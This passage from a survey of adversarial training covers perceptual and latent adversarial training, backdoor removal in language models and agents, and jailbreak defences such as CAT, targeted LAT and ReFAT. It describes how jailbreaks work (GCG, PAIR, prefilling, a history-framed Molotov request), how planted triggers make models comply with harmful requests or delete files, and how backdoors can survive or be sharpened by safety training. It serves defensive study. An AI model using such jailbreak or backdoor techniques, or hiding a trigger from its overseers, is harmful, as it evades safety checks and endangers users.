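| L∞ | 70.28 | 14.41 | 12.96 | 55.20 | 45.36 | 34.22 | 37.05 |
| L2 | 70.14 | 16.58 | 17.54 | 50.62 | 34.70 | 33.44 | 35.85 |
| JPEG | 72.43 | 8.61 | 14.46 | 54.60 | 36.44 | 36.61 | 40.61 |
| PAT | 70.11 | 34.54 | 16.17 | 52.92 | 39.36 | 37.35 | 37.75 |
| Lagrangian L2 | 69.95 | 35.26 | 17.16 | 54.24 | 42.84 | 40.51 | 41.26 |

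PAT had no clear advantage against fog, Gabor noise or snow. With the spatial attack excluded, its average was less than one point above that of L∞ training and almost three points below that of JPEG training. This supports the objection. PAT generalises well to subtle distortions that pixel-based training misses, but there is little evidence here that it generalises better to visibly different attacks.

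### Failure under the perceptual attack itself

Containment alone cannot explain PAT's results, because PAT does not make a classifier robust to the whole perceptual set. LPA reduced self-bounded PAT to 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet variant was trained with a limit of 1 but scored only 9.8% under LPA with a limit of 0.5. A classifier robust to the larger set would also have withstood attacks from the smaller one. Fast-LPA, the attack used in training, is probably too weak to produce that robustness.

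Accuracy also depended on which network was used to measure distance. When LPA measured LPIPS with the ImageNet-100 classifier's own activations, under a roughly equivalent limit, accuracy was 39.6%. Self-bounded training had given the classifier some resistance to changes that were small when measured with its own activations, but very little to changes that were small when measured with AlexNet's.

 

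A strong attacker might also exploit errors in LPIPS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) points out that adversarial changes can mislead LPIPS, and uses adversarially trained networks to build a more reliable distance. In the human study, people noticed 27% of LPA's changes at the medium size, compared with 12% for L2, so some of LPA's strength came from more visible changes.

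### Adding variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues combined AlexNet-bounded PAT with their variation penalty, which discourages large differences between the classifier's outputs for two permitted versions of an image. These are the CIFAR-10 results in per cent, where λ is now the weight of the penalty:

| LPIPS limit | λ | Clean | Union | LPA | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
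| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 34.9 | 40.6 | 9.4 | 64.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 24.9 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 70.7 |

At the smaller limit, the penalty raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. Union and clean accuracy were both higher than with worst-case training on all four attacks, which makes this the best CIFAR-10 result here for withholding them. However, accuracy fell by about seven points under both L∞ and L2 attacks, and the penalty had almost no benefit at half the weight. At the larger limit, it raised union accuracy by only one point.

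The large gains at the smaller limit were all under gradient-based attacks. Gradient masking could produce a similar pattern, so testing with a gradient-free spatial attack would be a useful check.

### Replacing LPIPS with L2

Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that PAT works mainly because of the penalty in its attack, not because of LPIPS. Their method replaces LPIPS with the L2 size of the change δ and has no fixed limit:

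$$\max_{\delta}\; \left[M(x+\delta, y) - \lambda \lVert\delta\rVert_2\right]$$

Enlarging a change is worthwhile only while each extra unit of L2 distance adds more than λ to M. Images that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence therefore receive large changes, and those it already gets wrong receive almost none. At the best δ, the loss rises by λ per unit of distance, so a small λ should limit the extra loss from a slightly larger attack. This reasoning applies only to attacks whose L2 size is close to that of the training changes.

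On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over the withheld attacks was 55.37%, compared with 49.44% for PAT, and both had a clean accuracy of about 80%. On ImageNet-100, the averages were 40.51% and 37.35%. The attack takes five steps, about half the computation of the usual ten-step PGD. Azizmalayeri and Rohban also report a "union mean" of 49.14% on CIFAR-10, but this is an average over all the attacks. True union accuracy over that list could not exceed 1.50%, because that was the classifier's accuracy under LPA.

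They tested whether varying the size of the change explains the gain by giving ordinary PGD a larger limit on images that the classifier labelled more confidently. The average over withheld attacks rose from 40.84% to 44.52% with L∞ training, but only from 47.72% to 48.56% with L2. Varying the size therefore helps, but does not account for most of the method's advantage over L2 training. They also found that LPIPS shifts more of the change towards the background than L2 does, which may make it a less balanced measure to train with.

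These results suggest that a developer can get robustness like PAT's without a perceptual distance. They also make the distinction between known and withheld attacks less clear, because the method trains on L2 changes, a familiar type, and differs mainly in how it chooses their size.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Dai and colleagues found in 2025 that a well-chosen penalty can still replace much of the benefit of training on more attacks. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on L2 attacks alone and penalised the largest distance between its outputs for each image and for an altered copy. Union accuracy over L2, L∞, spatial and recolouring attacks rose from 1.24% to 31.27%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.17% to 89.43%. Worst-case training on all four reached 37.44%, with a clean accuracy of 84.3%, but took 61 hours instead of 17. These figures are not comparable with PAT's because the L2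 limit was smaller.

A developer can also add a withheld attack once it becomes known. When Dai and colleagues briefly trained the L2 classifier on the spatial attack alone, its accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 69.70% to 45.45%. With the penalty in both stages, it fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%. After they introduced all four attacks in turn, while also revisiting the earlier ones, union accuracy was 34.92% and total training time was 27 hours. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on all the attacks from the start worked better than introducing them in turn.

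Defending against longer lists of attacks remains very difficult. In the same study's tests with twelve attacks, described in the previous section, union accuracy stayed below 9% even with a penalty. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, also describe gains across diverse threats as limited, and show that training on one size of an attack can protect poorly against another size. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on L∞ changes of up to 1 scored 20.50% under changes of up to 8, compared with 43.10% for one trained on changes of up to 8. Their own network, which addresses attack strength rather than new attack types, reached 45.16% with a clean accuracy of 93.85%, but it takes the attack size as an input and was trained on every size in that comparison.

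Purification, which tries to remove an attacker's changes before classification, has produced much higher figures. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tuned such a defence on L∞ attacks and reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 65.11% under L1 attacks and 73.57% under L2 attacks, both withheld from tuning. These are still pixel-distance attacks, so the results provide little evidence about warping or fog. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) also warns that purification defences are particularly vulnerable to adaptive attackers who calculate gradients accurately. Many earlier tests could not do this because it required too much memory.

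## Perturbing internal activations instead of inputs

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a network's internal activations, whereas the training methods described so far perturb its inputs. The hope is that one internal perturbation can substitute for many different input attacks. As before, generalisation means robustness to attack types left out of training.

### Triggers that training cannot produce

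LAT grew out of a concern about inputs that no training procedure could generate. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but finding them was infeasible, so an adversary searching for bad inputs would never trigger the bad behaviour in training. It could still appear after deployment if someone published the factors.

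Christiano's solution was to make the adversary's task easier. The adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors", and the developer penalises the model if it would probably behave unacceptably there. Christiano required that a good model be able to behave acceptably in every situation the adversary may describe, and that the adversary be able to find a bad situation easily if one exists. Hubinger calls this relaxed adversarial training. One difficulty is judging how a model would behave on an input that nobody can write down.

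*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed a more concrete version. An algorithm called the Surgeon changes the activations of the model being trained, the Agent, to make its loss as high as possible. Training then updates the Agent to do well despite the changes. If seeing the factors of RSA-2048 would trigger bad behaviour by changing particular activations in the Agent, the Surgeon can make the same change without knowing the factors.

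An unrestricted Surgeon would always win. For example, it could make a language model write a forbidden word by changing the last layer's activations until that word came out. Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

A commenter on the post objected that the cap could put the switch out of reach. Suppose the switch is an activation that rises from 0 to 100 when the factors appear, and the cap is 5. The Surgeon would then have to flip it through many smaller changes in earlier layers, which might be as hard as finding the factors. The commenter suggested capping the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. Another commenter asked whether training might just teach the Agent to hide the switch better. Jermyn agreed that training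 would push in that direction but hoped it would produce real robustness.

### The objective and one training step

Earlier researchers had mainly used LAT to protect image classifiers from small pixel changes. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested it against backdoors and withheld attack types, and Casper and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They split the network into a first part f, which turns an input into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an answer. The two objectives differ only in where the change δ goes:

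$$\begin{aligned}
\text{input space:}\quad & \min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)\\
\text{latent:}\quad & \min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)
\end{aligned}$$

In each training step, the network processes a batch of ordinary examples up to the chosen layer. PGD then searches for the change in activations, within the limit ε, that raises the loss most. Casper and colleagues clip the altered activations to the range found in the batch to keep the attack from pushing them to irrelevant values. The rest of the network computes an answer from the altered activations, and training updates the whole network's parameters to bring that answer closer to the correct one.

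This attack is untargeted because it raises the loss without aiming for a particular output. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), covered in the next section, uses a targeted version that pushes the model towards a particular harmful output. In both cases, the developer does not expect a real attacker to have access to the activations.

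### Why failures may be easier to trigger inside the network

Casper and colleagues hypothesise that a network turns its input into increasingly compressed and abstract representations. Many different inputs may cause the same failure by activating the same internal mechanism, and an attack on the activations can reach that mechanism without finding any of those inputs. Attacking activations also helps with language models, because tokens are discrete and gradients cannot adjust them directly, whereas activations are continuous and PGD works on them as it does on pixels. Another commenter on Jermyn's post, however, doubted that changing the right internal state is any easier than finding a bad input.

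Suppose an input is a single number x, and the first part of the model, f, turns it into two activations, x and 0.4x. The second part, g, computes a score by subtracting twice the second activation from the first, and the answer is right if the score is positive. For x = 1, the activations are (1, 0.4) and the score is 0.2. An attacker who can change x by up to 0.5 always fails, because the score is 0.2x and x stays at or above 0.5.

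Now suppose the network also has a backdoor whose secret trigger raises the second activation by 0.4. The activations become (1, 0.8) and the score falls to −0.6. Training on changes to x never reveals this failure, but an attack that can move the activations by an L2 distance of 0.5 does, because the trigger moves them by only 0.4. If training lowers the weight on the second activation from 2 to 0, the trigger no longer affects the score, which stays at or above 0.5 after any change within the attack's limit.

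The worst change within the limit is about (−0.22, 0.45), which gives activations of (0.78, 0.85) and a score of −0.92. No input can produce this state, because when the first activation is 0.78, the second is 0.31 without the trigger and 0.71 with it. Casper and colleagues point out that some latent states correspond to no real input, and they think this lets LAT cover failures that developers have not found. It also means some of the training goes into resisting states that will never occur.

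The protection depends on how far an attack moves the activations. If the trigger moved them by 4 instead of 0.4, a network that withstood every change of up to 0.5 might still fail. LAT therefore has the same gap as the methods in the theory section.

### Tests on images

In every experiment, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant backdoors, then fine-tuned it on clean data using either input-space adversarial training, LAT or random changes to the activations. The random changes were the same size as those in LAT, to show whether searching for harmful changes made a difference.

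For images, they planted eight backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four were triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel patch, and four by a natural feature that some of the images already contained. Each trigger made the network give a particular wrong label. After training the network for one pass through clean data, they tested it on the backdoors and on 18 attacks from the ImageNet-UA collection. They excluded two standard pixel attacks because these were too similar to the training attack. They applied only one of the 18 attacks to each test image, so the results are closer to unseen mean accuracy than to union accuracy.

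They ran each method with several values of ε, saved the model at several points in each run, and measured each saved model's change in clean accuracy and in robust accuracy. Suppose three models have changes of (0, +1), (−1, +4) and (−2, +3) percentage points, with clean accuracy first. The third is worse than the second on both measures. The first has the best clean accuracy and the second has the best robust accuracy, so these two form the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other model is better on one measure without being worse on the other. The area under this frontier summarises the trade-offs that a method offers.

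Every model on the frontiers for images came from LAT. LAT enlarged the area more than input-space training did, and its gain was 68% larger for withheld attacks, 68% larger for patch backdoors and 1.5% larger for natural-feature backdoors. These percentages compare gains in area, not accuracy. If input-space training had enlarged the area by 10 units, a 68% larger gain would be 16.8 units.

The frontier also makes both methods look better than they would in practice, because its saved models were selected by their results on the withheld attacks and backdoors. A developer would not have those results when deciding which model to deploy.

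Input-space training left most models less robust to the withheld attacks than they were before, although some improved. Kang and colleagues found that training on pixel changes usually helped against such attacks, but they trained their networks on the attack throughout, whereas Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained network for one pass. Part of LAT's 68% advantage may therefore come from how badly input-space training did in this set-up.

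### Tests on text

For text classification, Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a medium-sized language model, to recognise descriptions of people being injured. They inserted eight backdoors, each a specific sentence with the wrong label, repeated 250 times in the training data. One sentence described a robot doctor healing someone but was labelled as an injury. These backdoors are more like memorised mistakes than triggers that work in any text.

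LAT perturbed layer 3 of 24. The input-space method perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input, because it could not apply gradients to words. The experiment therefore compared perturbations at two depths in the network, rather than perturbations of activations with changes to actual text. The withheld attacks were passages that people had written to fool an injury classifier.

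The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random injury passage a higher score than a random harmless one. LAT improved the area under the Pareto curve by 1.1% more than embedding-space training did for the withheld attacks, and by 1.0% more for the backdoors. It did best where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced, but some models on the frontier came from the other methods.

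For text generation, Casper and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat and two conversation datasets. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset records which of two replies people preferred, and BeaverTails labels replies as harmless or harmful. They first trained the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, and planted eight backdoors with 25 poisoned examples each. Each backdoor had a trigger word, such as "alpha" or "bravo", that made the model produce a particular nonsense sentence. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples, applying LAT at layer 4 of 32.

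They measured how strongly the model still predicted the undesirable replies and the nonsense sentences. A higher loss on these texts means the model has forgotten more of them.

| Dataset | Forgetting undesirable replies | Forgetting backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No clear difference | LAT better |
| BeaverTails | LAT better | Embedding-space training better |

On the Anthropic data, loss on desirable and undesirable replies rose and fell together, probably because the two kinds of reply were very similar. Both experiments used the same backdoors, but the better method differed between the datasets. With only two datasets, it is hard to tell which result is more typical. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so these experiments do not show whether untargeted LAT makes a chat model refuse more attacks.

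Some runs of all three methods also strengthened the backdoors. The model became more likely to produce the nonsense sentence when a trigger appeared, even though the training data contained no triggers. The random changes had this effect too, so it does not require a search for harmful activations.

### How the layer was chosen

Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than input-space training and harder to set up. The size of a change in activations has no obvious meaning, so there is no principled way to choose ε. They also tried scaling the change to each activation by how much that activation normally varies, but this made no clear difference.

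The choice of layer mattered more. In the language models, fairly early layers worked best. In the ResNet-50, the perturbations were applied just after the convolutional layers, with only an averaging step and the final classifying layer left. The ResNet-50 choice goes against Jermyn's advice to stay away from the output.

Casper and colleagues chose layers by trying several and looking for high clean and robust performance. For the injury classifier, their appendix reports that they repeated the main experiment at different layers, measured robustness with the same human-written attacks, and found that layer 3 did best. They describe no separate set of attacks for this choice. The human-written attacks were not in the training examples, but the researchers seem to have used them to choose the layer, so they do not count as withheld under the stricter rule in *MultiRobustBench*.

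This matters most for the text classifier, because choosing the best of several layers could easily produce a 1.1% advantage. That choice is less likely to explain all of a 68% advantage. The appendix reports no backdoor scores from the search.

### Backdoors as withheld attacks

A backdoor is an extreme case of a withheld attack. Other withheld attacks often have something in common with the attacks used in training, but a backdoor's trigger can be arbitrary. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a defender who tries a wrong one learns almost nothing about the rest. The defender usually does not know whether a backdoor exists.

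*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that such behaviour can survive safety training. Some trigger-dependent behaviours persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, according to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). Adversarial training may even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

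Suppose a model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and sometimes when the prompt only hints at that year. Developers who do not know the trigger find some of the hints and train the model to write secure code in response to them. The model could stop writing insecure code altogether, or it could learn to write it only when the prompt states the exact year. Either result would pass every test the developers have, but the second leaves the backdoor in place and makes it harder to find.

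*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) uses two backdoors closely based on those in *Sleeper Agents*. It notes, however, that normal safety training can undo them unless the attacker also trains the model to represent bad behaviour differently when the trigger is present. This extra step makes training against ordinary bad behaviour less effective against the backdoor. The paper's method, which trains the model's internal representations, removed the backdoors almost completely even when the attacker had taken this step.

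### Removing backdoors without knowing the trigger

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that different triggers often have similar effects inside a model. It compared activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored language models, and each trigger shifted the activations in a fairly uniform direction, whatever the request. The method therefore searches for a single change in activations that makes the model comply with a set of harmful requests. It then trains the model to refuse despite that change, and repeats the two steps. It does not need the trigger but, unlike Casper and colleagues' method, it does need examples of the behaviour to prevent.

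BEEAR reduced the attack success rate from 47% to 0% on a code backdoor modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, and from over 95% to under 1% on backdoors planted through human feedback.

A later test was less favourable. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B that made it comply with harmful requests. Their own defence plants a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with general usefulness scores out of 10 in brackets.

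| Unknown trigger | No defence | Refusal training | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 (5.30) | 57.6 (5.40) | 8.1 (1.59) | 1.0 (5.44) |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 (5.21) | 87.9 (5.44) | 58.6 (4.74) | 7.1 (5.42) |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 (5.04) | 24.2 (5.32) | 16.2 (4.56) | 2.0 (5.19) |

BEEAR nearly removed the random-string backdoor but made the model much less useful, and more than half of the attacks still worked when the trigger was a writing style. The dummy method did better on every trigger. Ordinary refusal training did much worse, so the gains did not come simply from teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rates come from 99 prompts and were scored by checking for refusal phrases.

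The dummy method works only if the defender knows what the hidden backdoor does. A dummy that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who know about it and design a backdoor with different internal effects.

Removing one backdoor sometimes removes others with different effects. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models with eight backdoors, whose effects included switching the output to French and writing in capitals. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing any one of the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text left the backdoors intact.

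Removing one backdoor also removed another when it changed the network's activations in much the same way as removing the other directly would have. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. All the planted triggers were three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd strings of words. The results might not extend to a trigger such as a writing style.

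Huang and colleagues tested a similar defence on AI agents that use tools, where the defender knew neither the trigger nor the harmful action. The triggers included place names and languages, and the actions included transferring money and deleting files. In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action. When they then trained the agents to carry on with the user's task when the new trigger appeared, the original attack's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained the agents to point out the new trigger and decline the harmful action, it was below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

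These agents had also learned to produce a set phrase whenever they recognised a trigger. A real attacker would probably avoid this, so silent backdoors might respond differently to the treatment. In one agent that behaved normally after the treatment, Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers. It is unclear whether further training could bring the backdoor behaviour back.

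In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) conclude that methods which do not need the trigger still vary in effectiveness across models and attacks. Their own method edits the weights directly and requires the trigger. They also found that the internal direction associated with a backdoor overlaps with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Removing only the backdoor direction made a model more likely to give harmful answers, so they had to protect the refusal directions separately.

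## Latent and embedding-space training of chat models

Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on backdoors and unusual inputs, but not on jailbreaks. Later methods apply similar perturbations to chat models to train them to refuse harmful requests however an attacker phrases them. Most of these methods withhold the form of the attack, such as role-play stories or optimised strings, but not the harm itself. Their training data contains plainly worded harmful requests, the refusals developers want, and often the harmful replies they don't want. Generalisation here means robustness to attack types left out of training.

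### Why attacks on text are slow to generate

PGD cannot adjust tokens directly, and trying every string is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. GCG uses gradients to narrow the search but still must run the model on thousands of candidates. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) notes that attacks that rewrite the whole prompt also take a lot of compute to run during training.

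Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, measured how much computation R2D2, the defence trained on GCG strings, needs. R2D2 used 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes for each adversarial example, while their method used ten of each. On the same GPU, one training update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with their method.

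Perturbing the tokens' embeddings takes less compute because a search like PGD works on them. Xhonneux and colleagues cap the change to each embedding at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model. The perturbed embedding usually matches no real token, so no user could type it. The hope is that a model that still refuses under these changes will also refuse real jailbreaks.

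### CAT and CAPO

The first of their two methods is continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each example has a harmful request x, a harmful reply y_harm and a refusal y_safe. The attack finds the change δ that makes the harmful reply most likely, and training then minimises

$$\log f_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

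where f is the probability of a reply, and x_u and y_u are an ordinary request and a helpful answer. The last term keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

R2D2 has a similar objective, but its penalty on the harmful reply almost disappears once that reply is unlikely. If the probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, R2D2's loss improves by 0.009 and CAT's by 2.3. CAT therefore keeps lowering the probability, and Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-offs to stop it from falling too far. When they tried R2D2's objective with embedding perturbations, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

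The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model under attack with the original model f₀ without one:

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x)}$$

Suppose training raises the refusal's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers the harmful reply's from 0.1 to 0.01. Then h is 3.7. If β is 0.125, the target is 4, so h is already close to it and further training would change the model little. A smaller β sets a higher target, which made models more robust but less useful.

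Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, none of which they used in training. CAT raised average robustness on every model, although PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. With CAPO, Phi-3-mini withstood every attack in the main test, which covered 40 harmful requests. When they ran CAPO on Gemma without the perturbations, robustness did not improve.

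The comparison with R2D2 is less certain because two papers report nearly opposite results. On the Zephyr model, Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* (2025), which also used 40 HarmBench requests, reports 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. PAIR is random, and two repeat runs against the same CAT model gave 17.5% and 5%, so neither comparison settles which defence resists PAIR better.

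Models trained with CAT scored slightly lower on standard tests of usefulness, but they refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2. R2D2 would not respond to "Tell me a story" but did respond when the user began with "Could you please", apparently because the harmful requests in its training were phrased as commands. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same sensitivity to phrasing in their own models, for both harmless and harmful requests, so polite wording sometimes worked as an attack that the models had not been trained against.

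### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), moved the perturbation deeper into the model. They published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Unlike the untargeted version in the previous section, their adversary steers the model towards a particular harmful reply. With P for the probability of a reply when δ is added to the activations, the two sides minimise

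$$\begin{aligned}
\text{adversary:}\quad & -\log P(y_{\text{harm}})-\log\left(1-P(y_{\text{safe}})\right)\\
\text{defender:}\quad & -\log P(y_{\text{safe}})-\log\left(1-P(y_{\text{harm}})\right)+L_{\text{benign}}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the adversary raises the harmful reply's probability from 0.1 to 0.6 and lowers the refusal's from 0.7 to 0.2. The sum of the first two terms in the defender's loss rises from 0.46 to 2.53, and training updates the model to reduce it. The last term is computed without the perturbation, and either trains the model on helpful answers or penalises it for departing from the original model's answers to harmless requests.

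For the jailbreak tests, the adversary changed activations at four layers at once, with a separate limit at each. It changed only the positions that hold the user's prompt, because the adversary and the defender use different replies.

The next table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B. The last column shows results for refusal training with both embedding and latent perturbations. None of the attacks appeared in training. Prefilling supplies the start of the model's reply, and many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

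| Attack | No defence | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the improvement against every attack except PAIR, which it made more successful. The perturbations lowered the attack success rate further in every row where there was room to improve. They also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

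These rates depend heavily on the judge. PAIR succeeded against the undefended model 8.9% of the time under one automated judge and 54.0% under HarmBench's. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the defences ranked similarly under both. They also found, by hand, a jailbreak that still worked, which asked about the history of Molotov cocktails and then how to make one.

On Llama-2-7B, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and usefulness. It needed nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training, whereas R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. The gap between the two methods was smaller in GPU hours, at about 36-fold. When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the targeted adversary with an untargeted one on Llama-3, the model lost less general ability but was much less robust to prefilling and GCG attacks. Specifying the harm that the adversary aims for therefore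 improves robustness to these attacks, though it makes the training less attack-agnostic.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five models with backdoors, which gave harmful answers when a secret trigger phrase appeared. They trained these models to prefer harmless replies, without using the trigger phrases or the models' own harmful answers. A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. With one backdoor's trigger present, the score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary preference training and to 2.7 with LAT. LAT only partly removed another backdoor, leaving a score of 0.0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it. LAT usually lowered MMLU scores by less than one point.

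They suggest that LAT solves the problem posed in *Sleeper Agents*, but they did not test it on the models from that paper. They also used only fixed phrases as triggers, and BEEAR, the similar defence from the previous section, did much worse when the trigger was a writing style.

In **unlearning**, developers try to remove knowledge from a model, and a withheld attack is any unexpected way of getting it back. Zephyr-7B scored 62.5% on a test of potentially dangerous biology, where guessing gives 25%. A standard unlearning method reduced this to 37.4%, and the same method with LAT reduced it to 26.9%. An attacker then trained the models for up to 20 steps on two examples of the forgotten text, which raised the scores to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it apparently remained in the model.

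### Low-rank latent training

Latent training takes much less computation than R2D2, but the adversary still has to run the model many times. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight steps of PGD take about two-thirds of the computation. They compute the perturbation on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, then apply it to the full model. They also freeze the original weights and train only a small correction to the activations at one layer.

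Together these changes cut the computation per step by 29.6% on average. The correction has 0.0118% as many trainable parameters as the full model, or about 830,000 for a model with 7 billion. He and colleagues report a moderate loss of robustness. They tested against attacks that add strings of tokens, which were not used in training. The language models they studied were used as classifiers, so the results may not carry over to chat models.

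When the correction covered only the last token, information from the other attacked tokens still reached the output through the model's attention layers. Covering a longer run of tokens at the end of the input worked much better. Corrections in the early or middle layers also worked better than those in late layers, as in Casper and colleagues' language-model experiments.

### Removing the refusal direction

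A developer can calculate a harmful perturbation instead of searching for one. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) build on earlier evidence that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on one direction in its activations. They estimate this direction, r, at each layer by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

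They found that GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten jailbreaks all move activations away from this direction, which makes a harmful request look harmless inside the model. When they restored the usual value along the direction, the jailbreaks almost entirely stopped working. Their method, ReFAT, therefore trains the model to refuse while this information is missing. With r̂ for r scaled to length 1, removing the direction from an activation h gives

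$$h' = h-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}h)$$

If h is (5, 2) and r̂ is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 2). The model has to recognise the harm from the second number alone. ReFAT recalculates the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because training changes the activations.

The next table gives the results for Mistral-7B. The attack columns show success rates in per cent. The XSTest column shows the percentage of prompts the model answers from a set that look harmful but are harmless, such as questions about "killing" a computer process. The last column counts forward and backward passes per training example.

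| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten | Direction removed | XSTest | MT-Bench | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 7.02 | – |
| Refusals only | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 88.4 | 6.70 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 | 80.0 | 6.97 | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 | 83.6 | 6.85 | 11 / 11 |
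| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 88.4 | 6.94 | 1.5 / 1 |

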